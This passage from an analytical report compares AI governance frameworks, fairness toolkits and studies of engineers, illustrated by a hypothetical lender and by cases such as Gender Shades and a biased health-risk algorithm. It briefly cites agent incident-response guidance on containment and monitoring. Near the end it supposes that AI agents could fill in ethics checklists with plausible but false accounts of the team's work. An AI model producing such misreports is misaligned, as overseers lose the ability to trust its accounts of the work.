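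The other frameworks are less likely to reveal the problem. A lender that followed NIST's suggestions would see the problem only if it calculated at least two suitable metrics. The EU group's question about other definitions of fairness would raise the subject, but a team could discuss definitions without calculating anything. A model card has room for several metrics, but the lender's card had only one. Microsoft's requirement for loans concerns approval rates, so a team there would find the 12-point gap and would probably notice the conflict when it tried to justify the gap with repayment rates. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the lender could get its certificate before anyone had calculated a fairness metric.

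Microsoft is the clearest about who decides. The product team sets the maximum difference, named reviewers approve its impact assessment, and the Office of Responsible AI can step in if the use is sensitive. NIST and ISO both expect an organisation to assign responsibilities, so an auditor could ask who is responsible for the credit model, but that person could be the head of sales. The toolkits and documentation templates have no procedure for deciding. The EU group asks whether developers consulted affected communities about the definition of fairness, which is probably the closest any of the six comes to giving applicants a say.

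The lender therefore needs a toolkit to find the conflict and something like Microsoft's approval procedure to settle it. It should set up the procedure first. Otherwise the engineer who runs the toolkit may end up deciding herself, by reporting the metric she considers most important.

### What agreement on principles hides

All six frameworks cover fairness, but they require very different work. A toolkit requires the lender to calculate a gap between groups. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the lender could write a few paragraphs about fairness in an impact assessment. For the EU group's list, it could hold a meeting about which definition of fairness to use. It could do any one of these without doing the others.

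The same is true of transparency. The lender could publish a model card, train its loan officers to explain the scores, or test whether applicants understand their refusal letters. Only the test would show whether applicants had learned why they were refused.

Levene and colleagues found similar differences when they compared principles from the EU, NIST, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. All four call for AI to be fair. In the comparison, NIST recommends rigorous testing for bias, the OECD recommends dealing with bias in training data, and the UK centre recommends continuous monitoring for unintended consequences. At the lender, three different people could do these jobs at different times. The full documents overlap more than this brief comparison suggests. NIST, for example, also recommends monitoring.

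Even the definitions of key terms can differ between sources. Levene and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, use "interpretability" for how a system reached a decision and "explainability" for why, while NIST uses the two terms the other way round. If an American lender asked a British supplier for evidence of "interpretability", it might receive an account of the model's inner workings when it wanted reasons that an applicant could understand.

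They suggest that everyone use ISO's definitions. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but two organisations could agree on what "fairness" means and still disagree about whether it requires running a test or holding a meeting.

These differences matter most when an organisation uses one framework as evidence that it has followed another. NIST matches its fairness subcategory with ISO controls on impact assessment, so a compliance officer could mark the NIST item complete based on an ISO certificate, even though nobody has compared error rates for men and women.

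### The OECD catalogue

The OECD keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and tags each one with the aims it serves. Papademas and colleagues analysed all 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for meeting certain criteria.

Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools addressed explainability or digital security, and very few addressed environmental effects. The researchers suggest that organisations find it easier to publish information than to make decisions understandable. So the lender would find plenty of help describing its model, but less help telling an applicant why it refused her.

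The catalogue also divides tools by type. Technical tools, such as software libraries, mostly addressed transparency, robustness and fairness. Procedural tools, such as checklists and templates, mostly addressed transparency, fairness and privacy. Educational tools, such as courses, were the least common. This gap matters because the studies of fairness toolkits described earlier found that many engineers misunderstood the metrics, which another software library wouldn't necessarily fix.

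The trust marks covered testing and operation more than design and data collection. Papademas and colleagues worry that this makes ethics a final inspection, when problems are expensive to fix. Some of the imbalance is natural, since a certifier needs something to inspect. But the lender's worst data problem, the absence of applicants whom the previous model refused, begins at data collection. A certifier who started at the testing stage would probably test the model on data with the same gap.

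Most of the marks were for people inside companies, especially data scientists, developers and business leaders, and few were for policymakers or the public sector.

Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without checking them, so some of the gaps they found may come from the labels. Software that tests a model against attackers, for example, could be labelled as either robustness or security. The results also depend on what the OECD chose to include, and with only 24 trust marks, a few additions could change the pattern.

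A count of tools doesn't show how good they are or how many people use them. One reliable explanation library could help more engineers than 50 transparency templates. The catalogue is good evidence of where people have put their effort, but weaker evidence of what engineers lack.

### The review of 226 tools

Kuehnert and colleagues searched two academic databases for papers describing tools. They found 1,313 different papers and selected from them 226 tools with concrete instructions for a recognisable role or stage of development. Two of the researchers labelled a small sample independently and largely agreed, scoring 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

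The published percentages for stages and roles cover only the 82 tools (36.3%) with evidence that someone checked their usability or effectiveness. One tool can cover several stages.

| Stage | Share of the 82 tools | A decision the lender makes at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build | 17.1% | Whether a model would improve on loan officers' judgment |
| Formulating the problem | 32.9% | Whether to predict late payments or eventual repayment |
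| Collecting data | 50.0% | Which past loans to include |
| Processing data | 53.7% | What to do about missing ages |
| Modelling | 59.8% | Which type of model to train |
| Testing | 47.6% | Whether the software handles unusual applications without errors |
| Validation | 51.2% | Whether accuracy and gaps between groups are good enough for release |
| Deployment | 23.2% | How loan officers should use the scores |
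| Monitoring | 26.8% | How large a fall in accuracy should trigger a review |

Most of the 82 tools were for developers, and 53.7% were for designers. Far fewer were for the people who use a system's output (11.0%), the communities the system affects (9.8%) or organisational leaders, who usually decide whether to build it. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gave affected communities a part in deciding whether a system was worth building.

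The six frameworks address the decision of whether to use AI at all better than the tools in the review do. NIST suggests considering alternatives that don't use AI, and Microsoft requires its teams to explain how a system will solve the customer's problem. But the lender's directors would find many more tools for improving a credit model than for deciding whether they need one.

The shortage at the deployment stage also matters, because people can use the same score differently. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline where senior staff were more likely than others to pass a report on for investigation. If the lender's loan officers vary in the same way, an applicant's chances could depend on who handles her application. A fairness toolkit that checks only the model's scores would not detect that difference.

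The researchers warn that published papers may over-represent well-funded fields and regions, and that stages and roles overlap in practice. They also left out very narrow tools, such as those with a single explanation method. Most of these tools are probably for developers, so the real imbalance may be even larger.

The 36.3% figure could understate or overstate how many tools have been checked. It counts only checks that a tool's creators mention in its documentation, so it leaves out later tests by other people. But it also counts model cards as checked because of two hypothetical case studies, which are little evidence that a tool works in a real company. The paper also gives the number of unchecked tools as 151, although 226 minus 82 is 144.

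### Why the reviews seem to disagree

By contrast, *POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55.2% of the 138 frameworks in the team's earlier review supported only the requirements stage of development. Just 5.7% covered every phase, and 9.2% provided tools.

Baldassarre and colleagues included many statements of principle, which are most useful at the start of a project, whereas Kuehnert and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers. Trust marks, which usually apply to a finished system, are uncommon in both reviews. The lender will therefore find plenty of principles for its first planning meeting, software for its engineers and certificates for the finished system, but much less that connects them.

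Monitoring, for example, was one of the two stages that the OECD's trust marks covered most often, but only about a quarter of the tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' figures addressed it. A lender could easily have to show that it monitors its model but have no suitable tool for doing so. Practitioners seem to want such tools. In a survey of 34 people by Baldassarre and colleagues, 91% rated a tool for monitoring a model after release positively, although the researchers recruited from companies they already worked with.

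### Language models and agents

Datasheets, model cards and the original fairness toolkits suit the lender's credit model well, because it has one training dataset and makes one kind of prediction, which can eventually be checked for approved applicants. They are harder to apply to the refusal letters, because the lender didn't train the language model that writes them, the supplier can replace that model, and there are many acceptable ways to write the same letter.

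Buying a model also changes which tools the lender needs. The supplier collects and processes the data and trains the model, which are among the stages with the most tools. The lender still has to handle the four stages with the fewest tools, which are deciding whether to use a language model, defining its task, putting it into service and monitoring it. It also has to test the letters, but many existing tests are for predictions in a table.

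Agents add more parts to a system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes a typical agent system as a generative model plus "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools. Some systems contain several agents and more software to coordinate them. The lender might buy the language model from one company and the scaffolding from another, then connect both to its own credit model.

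Such a system can fail even when each part works. Suppose version 2 of the credit model used reason code 14 for low income, and version 3 uses it for missed payments. The new scores are accurate and the language model writes clearly, but the language model still has the old list of codes, so every letter based on code 14 gives the wrong reason. Even excellent model cards for both models would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the lender would have to test the two models together.

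NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 adapt more easily to systems like this because they concern how an organisation works and already cover outside suppliers. Their generality also helps, but it means a lender can have a sound procedure for managing suppliers and still not think to check its reason codes.

Several changes in 2025 and 2026 address language models and agents more directly:

- The separate developer and deployer chapters in Microsoft's rewritten standard would suit the lender well, but they bind only Microsoft.
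- The EU AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models should help the lender answer questions about the language model, though not about its own combination of parts.
- The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot tested whole applications, though few of them were agents.
- NIST's November 2026 draft on attacks has a new index of attacks on agents. The October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA adds ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents, such as monitoring for unexpected activity and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.
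- The OCC's 2026 framework for bank examiners covers risks from vendors and includes an illustrative way of sorting agents into risk tiers.

Microsoft's division between developers and deployers comes closest to addressing the lender's problem, because it allows for a company being responsible for a system it didn't build. How responsibility should be divided between companies is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

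If a letter gives the wrong reason because of code 14, the language model's supplier can say that its model followed the list it had, the scaffolding company that its software passed on the right code, and the lender's credit team that it documented the change. The lender shouldn't wait for NIST to settle this. It can name one person who must approve any change to any part and test a sample of complete letters before the new version goes into service. Its contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before replacing a component, because otherwise nobody at the lender will know that a new test is due.

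## What engineers do when they are given the guidance

Even if the lender had guidance for every stage of its work, it would depend on its engineers to follow that guidance. *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on whether developers decide differently when they have a code of ethics in front of them. The code came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, and covers all software, not only AI. Because the code is a statement of principles, the experiment is more relevant to documents like the EU's guidelines than to a testing toolkit.

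### The ACM code experiment

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. In an online questionnaire, each imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, many based on programmers' posts in an online forum, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

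The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma was whether to copy company source code to a personal drive in order to work at home. Whether or not they had the code of ethics, 84% of professionals chose to stay late at the office instead. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. Of the professionals who had the code of ethics, 43% were willing to write software to evade tests, compared with 38% of those who didn't have it.

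That gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 percentage points fewer people willing to cheat among those given the code to about 24 points more. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single dilemma only if the true difference was roughly 27 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence on whether there is a small one.

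The study's design also limits what the null result means. Both groups were told that their employer cared about ethics, so the researchers compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. They measured what people said they would do after one reading and no training. McNamara and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that a code can give employees a reason to refuse an unethical request. The questionnaire couldn't detect that benefit because nobody was pressing the participants to choose badly.

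McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices, and others that found no effect. Murphy-Hill still considered it admirable for the ACM to maintain a robust code, but wanted to know what else might influence developers (NC State, 2018).

In the experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. The story itself may not be the cause, because the researchers hadn't assigned this knowledge at random and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it would cost the lender very little to start its training with the case of a real applicant who received a false reason for a refusal, and only then introduce the principle of transparency.

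### What practitioners report

Most other research on engineers consists of asking them about their work. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 such studies describes real changes since 2019. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Companies have created specialist jobs, such as responsible-AI engineer and policy analyst. In studies before 2022, many participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, but in studies since 2023 many were already using such tools. A few companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

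Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams that have to work within deadlines and budgets set by product managers. Some said they had time only for superficial bias tests. The work is even harder for startups, which are often struggling to survive and have no dedicated staff. More than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise, even among people whose job is responsible AI, and more than 100 report that the available guidance is too abstract to apply.

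These findings are compatible with the growth in jobs and tools. The lender could appoint a head of responsible AI, install a toolkit, and give her the finished credit model two days before release. A survey would record the new role and tool. She would have time to calculate the gap between men and women, but not to find out what caused it.

The review counts papers, so three-quarters of papers does not mean three-quarters of companies. The interview studies averaged 27 participants, mostly in the United States and Europe, and people who are asked about obstacles will name some. The apparent progress may also be exaggerated, because once companies have specialists, researchers can recruit them, and specialists know more than the ordinary developers interviewed for earlier studies. The review covers papers only up to August 2025, and most of those concern predictive models, like the lender's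 credit model, rather than language models.

Practitioners also told Deng and colleagues that customer demand and regulation, including laws that hadn't yet taken effect, helped persuade managers to provide more support. If they are right, the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules weakens engineers' case for that support, because an engineer at the lender can no longer tell her manager that the deadline is a few months away.

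But legal pressure can also lead companies to adopt procedures without changing their practices. Deng and colleagues compare AI governance with American anti-discrimination law, where vague requirements led companies to set up formal personnel procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of care, even at companies that had not changed how they treated people. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The lender would then have to produce the form that recorded the six-point gap and explain why it accepted the gap.

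### Whether people like the guidance and whether they act on it

Interviews can reveal that engineers lack time, but not whether a particular tool would help if they had more time. Tool developers could test this but mostly haven't. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications about 27 responsible-AI tools and found that only four discussed effectiveness directly. One of those four was about a classroom exercise and another about pilot workshops. The rest mostly concerned usability.

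Many of the evaluations also studied one person using a tool alone, although people usually build AI systems in teams. In one study, the researchers told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker and review a colleague's analysis. This made the study easier to run, but no participant had to persuade a colleague to act on the findings. Berman and colleagues gathered the tools in late 2022 and picked them for variety, so their figures apply only to their sample.

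*RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of what usability research can and can't establish. The researchers drew on 17 papers to write 22 guidelines for designers, engineers and managers, linked them to ISO standards and the EU's AI Act, and put them on digital cards. For each card, the user answers whether the team has followed the guideline and, if so, writes down how. If the team hasn't followed it, the user decides whether it should have, and if not, moves the card to a pile marked inapplicable.

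Fourteen AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company tried the cards for up to 20 minutes while thinking about their own projects. They spent the same time on a Microsoft fairness checklist. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the cards averaged 66 and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 thought the guidelines were useful for raising awareness and learning.

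The gap in scores is hard to attribute to the guidelines themselves, because participants saw the guidelines in a purpose-built interactive tool and the checklist on a web page. Nobody followed the projects afterwards to see what changed. Participants also considered the less popular checklist relevant to audits and certification.

While planning the cards, the researchers interviewed ten other practitioners about what they wanted. One asked for a tool that "should not make me anxious and feel like I have not done enough". That is reasonable, but an engineer at the lender who has never compared error rates for men and women hasn't done enough, and a tool has failed if she can use it without finding that out. She could also answer no twice and put the fairness-testing guideline in the inapplicable pile.

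Larger surveys have the same weakness. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 guidelines for developers who use AI in their own programming, based on answers from 860 Microsoft employees. In August and September 2026, another 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. In 89% of ratings, excluding "unsure" answers, the developer wanted to adopt the guideline. The researchers warn that people may have endorsed guidelines they wouldn't keep following in daily work. Keen developers are probably overrepresented too, since only 8.3% of those invited at Microsoft and GitHub responded.

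Developers' approval of guidance therefore poorly predicts its effect. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, but 40% would still have written the test-evading software.

### Checklists and charters inside companies

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, introduced the Microsoft checklist that did badly on usability. The researchers designed it with 48 practitioners, reasoning that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't suit their needs. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*, people in aviation, medicine and structural engineering have misused or ignored badly introduced checklists.

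Madaio and colleagues concluded that a checklist could turn improvised fairness work into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who already care about it. For example, the lender's engineer may know that the model refuses too many creditworthy women. Without a checklist, she can raise the concern only as an individual. If the company requires an answer to the question before release, her manager has to either deal with the problem or sign off on ignoring it.

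This only works if the question suits the system. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist, because general-purpose guidance can be too vague for a particular product. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers in this study rewrote items and built them into their existing tools. For the lender, a general item about possible harms could become an instruction to compare 50 refusal letters with the scores behind them. But a team under pressure could also replace a hard question with an easy one, so somebody outside the team should approve the changes.

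How people apply a charter is much less predictable when it lacks such questions. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long assessment of practice at LVMH, a luxury-goods group with more than 50 largely independent business units. The group had issued a charter with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. The charter formally applied to every unit, but the group was still developing a way to check compliance.

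Units used the charter in very different ways. Some measured fairness when they tested a model, while others measured only performance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who championed responsible AI (RAI). The group also supplied technical tools for measuring fairness and explaining outputs, but teams often couldn't connect them to the principles, and typically had no answer to questions such as "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" Teams often had no single person or committee to take a high-risk project to, and a unit could deal with an incident without the rest of the group learning from it.

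The problem at LVMH was that nobody had settled who would choose a metric or what would happen if a model did badly on it, even though the company had enough principles and software. A bank with separate divisions for mortgages, car loans and credit cards could easily end up in the same position, with each division following the same charter but defining a fair approval rate differently.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend requiring a few practices in every unit, such as documenting models, while providing central tools and letting units decide the rest. This proposal is sensible but untested. LVMH employees co-wrote the study, which should have improved its access but may have softened its conclusions. The assessors relied on interviews, written answers and documents and did not examine code or system data, so they couldn't tell whether the units that measured fairness had fairer systems.

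### Mittelstadt's argument

Mittelstadt (2019) had argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this kind of gap should be expected. Many AI guidelines resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, which doctors have used with some success. But according to Mittelstadt, medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

The first is a common aim, together with fiduciary duties, which require putting another person's interests ahead of one's own. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. The lender wants profitable loans, and sometimes it gains by refusing someone who would have repaid, because checking her case properly would cost more than her loan would earn. Private hospitals also need to make money, and lenders already have legal duties to applicants, but the contrast mostly holds because a duty to give an applicant honest reasons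 is much narrower than a duty to act in her interest.

The second is a professional history, with norms that members learn and pass on. Defenders can say that every profession starts without one, and the growth in specialist jobs suggests that a profession of sorts is forming around responsible AI. The ACM adopted its code of ethics in 1972, but only 39 of the 105 experienced developers in McNamara and colleagues' experiment knew before the study that it existed.

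Third, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. This premise is the most dated, because engineers now have plenty of methods too. But few of these are proven, since most of the tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' review came with no evidence that anyone had checked them.

The last support is legal and professional accountability. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) argues that a doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software developer needs no licence and bodies such as the ACM cannot stop anyone from working. Defenders can answer that the law can hold companies responsible instead, as the EU's AI Act does. That gives the lender's directors a reason to care about the credit model, but it does less for the engineer who objects to a release. She has no professional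 body to back her refusal, and her colleague has no licence to lose by agreeing to do the work.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is modest, since almost nobody claims that principles *alone* can *guarantee* anything. The EU's expert group defined trustworthy AI as lawful as well as ethical and robust. Principles might also do some good without guaranteeing it, or do it indirectly. Corrêa and colleagues, who criticize voluntary guidelines, describe how debates in bioethics gradually influenced legislation on subjects such as cloning. They conclude that AI needs regulation more than further suggestions. But their example also supports the defenders of principles, because the ethical debate came before the legislation, as the EU's guidelines came before the AI Act.

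Mittelstadt's argument is therefore strong against a company that publishes a charter and does nothing more. It is weaker against a framework like Microsoft's, whose named reviewers and written limits are attempts to build some of the missing supports. The argument also assumes that the four supports are what make principles work in medicine. Corrêa and colleagues cite the ACM experiment in support of their case, but it shows only that a code had no visible effect on developers. It doesn't show that the code would have worked on people who could lose a professional licence.

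### The surgical checklist

Medicine offers a partial test of that assumption. Surgeons have all four of Mittelstadt's supports, and researchers have measured what happened to patients when hospitals gave surgical teams new guidance.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming who the patient is and which operation they are about to have. The surgical team goes through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%.

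AI researchers like to cite this success. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, for example, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) say the checklist significantly reduced complications and deaths when they explain why they introduced one for scientific papers.

The result did not carry over well to a whole health system. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The 30-day death rate fell from 0.71% in the three months before a hospital adopted the checklist to 0.65% in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The true effect in Ontario could have been a worthwhile improvement or nothing, but it was almost certainly not the near-halving of deaths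 reported at the first eight hospitals.

There are at least three explanations, and the two studies can't separate them. Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. The first study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the first study, local leaders trained the staff, and observers recorded what the teams did. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it for almost every operation, but those reports don't show whether the surgeon stopped to listen.

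If the third explanation is even partly right, Mittelstadt's four supports are not enough. Ontario's surgeons had licences, a long professional tradition and a shared aim with their patients, yet the same list of questions helped them much less. The lender should expect at least as much variation among its engineers, who have fewer of these supports.

Reported use of a checklist is likely to exceed real use. Pineau and colleagues' checklist for the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, included a question about whether authors had supplied their code. About 40% answered yes when they first submitted their papers, but at least one reviewer confirmed the answer for only 71.5% of those papers. Some of the other answers were probably true, because a reviewer can overlook a link. Reviewers recorded 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but said they had looked at the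 code in only 2,255 of those cases (43%).

Papers that came with code also received higher scores from reviewers. The code may have reassured the reviewers, or careful researchers may write better papers and also share their code. The second explanation would be another case of selection bias.

### Introducing guidance at the lender

The lender could focus on copying how surgical teams use the checklist, more than its wording. A surgical team answers together, out loud, just before a step that it can't undo. The lender's equivalent would be a half-hour meeting just before a new credit model or language model goes into service. The credit engineer, the person responsible for the letters and a loan officer could answer a handful of questions that it is possible to get wrong. "How many of this week's 50 sample letters gave the wrong reason?" is a better question than "Have you considered explainability?"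 because the engineer has to look at the letters to answer it.

Any of the three should be able to stop the release. Otherwise the meeting will repeat the problem described in Deng and colleagues' review, where people know about a risk but lack the authority to act on it. The lender also has to set aside time for the questions, because if the deadline doesn't change, the team will answer them in whatever time is left. Some practitioners get around this by adding fairness work to a review the company already requires, such as a privacy assessment. The lender could do the same before it has a separate process.

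Having engineers answer aloud also makes it harder for them to hand the task to AI, as developers now do with so much of their work. Choudhuri and colleagues note that AI agents write much of the documentation for software, and that teams often accept it with little human review. An agent could fill in all 22 of Constantinides and colleagues' cards in seconds, with a plausible account of how the team had followed each one, so a completed form would not be evidence that an engineer had read the questions. An agent could less easily replace an engineer at a meeting where a loan officer asks why a letter cites the applicant's income as the problem.

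## What happened to deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far covers only what engineers write, say or do. In a few cases, researchers also measured a real system after someone applied a practice the frameworks recommend, such as testing each group separately or bringing in an outside assessor. None of these cases tests a whole framework, but they show what single practices can achieve.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

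The best-known case concerns software that classifies people's gender from photographs. Joy Buolamwini began the research in 2016 for her master's thesis at MIT, after struggling with face-detection systems herself, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three commercial systems, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

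The test set consisted of photographs of parliamentarians. Women made up 44.6% of it and people with darker skin 46.4%, whereas some widely used datasets had as few as 22.5% women and 5.4% people with darker skin. The balance matters because errors on a small group barely change the overall error rate. If darker-skinned women make up 3% of a test set and the software gets 35% of them wrong, they add only about one percentage point to that rate.

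The three companies received the results privately in December 2017, and the public learned their names the following February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test, from August 2018, of the same companies plus Amazon and Kairos. In both tests, every system made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between their error rate and that of the group with the fewest errors.

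| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Publicity is a plausible cause of the improvement. IBM released a new version after 66 days and the other two companies after about 190, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Errors also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, but this is only weak evidence because error rates for light-skinned men were already close to zero.

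The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is of limited use because there are no 2017 results for them, which a difference-in-differences calculation would need. Their overall error rates in August 2018 were 8.7% and 6.6%, within the range of the three named companies' rates in 2017 (6.2% to 12.1%). Amazon and Kairos may not have improved while the others did, or they may have started with higher error rates and improved just as fast. The researchers also had particular reasons for choosing them, since police were using Amazon's software and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit.

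The effects of publicity and information are also hard to separate. The three named companies learned how their own products had performed and might have fixed them even if the results had stayed private. Kairos knew about the publicity and took the subject seriously, but six months later its software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that reading about a competitor's errors has less effect than receiving your own error rates, although Kairos was also much smaller and had fewer people to do the work.

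An error rate can depend heavily on how it is measured. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence. The lender could make its credit model look more accurate in the same way, by leaving out applications close to the cut-off, where many of the wrongful refusals occur.

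The improvement was real but narrow. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Efforts to fix one problem could also cause another. IBM built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs without giving the site's users a chance to consent.

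Two of the three companies later withdrew the improved feature. IBM left the facial-recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft stopped offering gender inference as part of the changes it attributes to its Responsible AI Standard. The case is good evidence that companies can reduce a gap between groups within months once they decide to, but weaker evidence about what made them decide. Because outsiders started the process, the case also provides little evidence about whether a company following a framework would have found the problem itself.

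### The health-risk algorithm

In a second case, a system passed a fairness test but still treated people unfairly. American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a score, and automatically identified those in the top 3% for the programme.

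At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the software predicted each patient's medical costs and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had more difficulty getting care or less reason to trust it.

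The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An engineer who ran these figures through a fairness toolkit would have seen no problem, because the toolkit would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. The fault was that cost was a poor measure of health, a problem of what NIST calls construct validity. NIST's framework raises this issue, but an engineer could assess it properly only by obtaining separate data on patients' health.

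Human oversight did not correct much of the bias either. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

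Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

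The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The much-cited 84% figure comes from an experiment on existing records. The experiment shows that choosing a better target can remove most of a measured bias without any special fairness algorithm, which is useful to know before trying a toolkit's mitigation methods. When the study appeared, putting the change into the product was still a goal, so the figure is not evidence that any additional Black patient received care.

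The lender could make the same mistake if it trained its model to predict profit. Customers who repay early pay less interest, so the model would give some very reliable people low scores. Comparing predicted with actual profit for men and women would not reveal this, because the predictions could be accurate for both.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model meant to warn staff which patients would develop sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

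The Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

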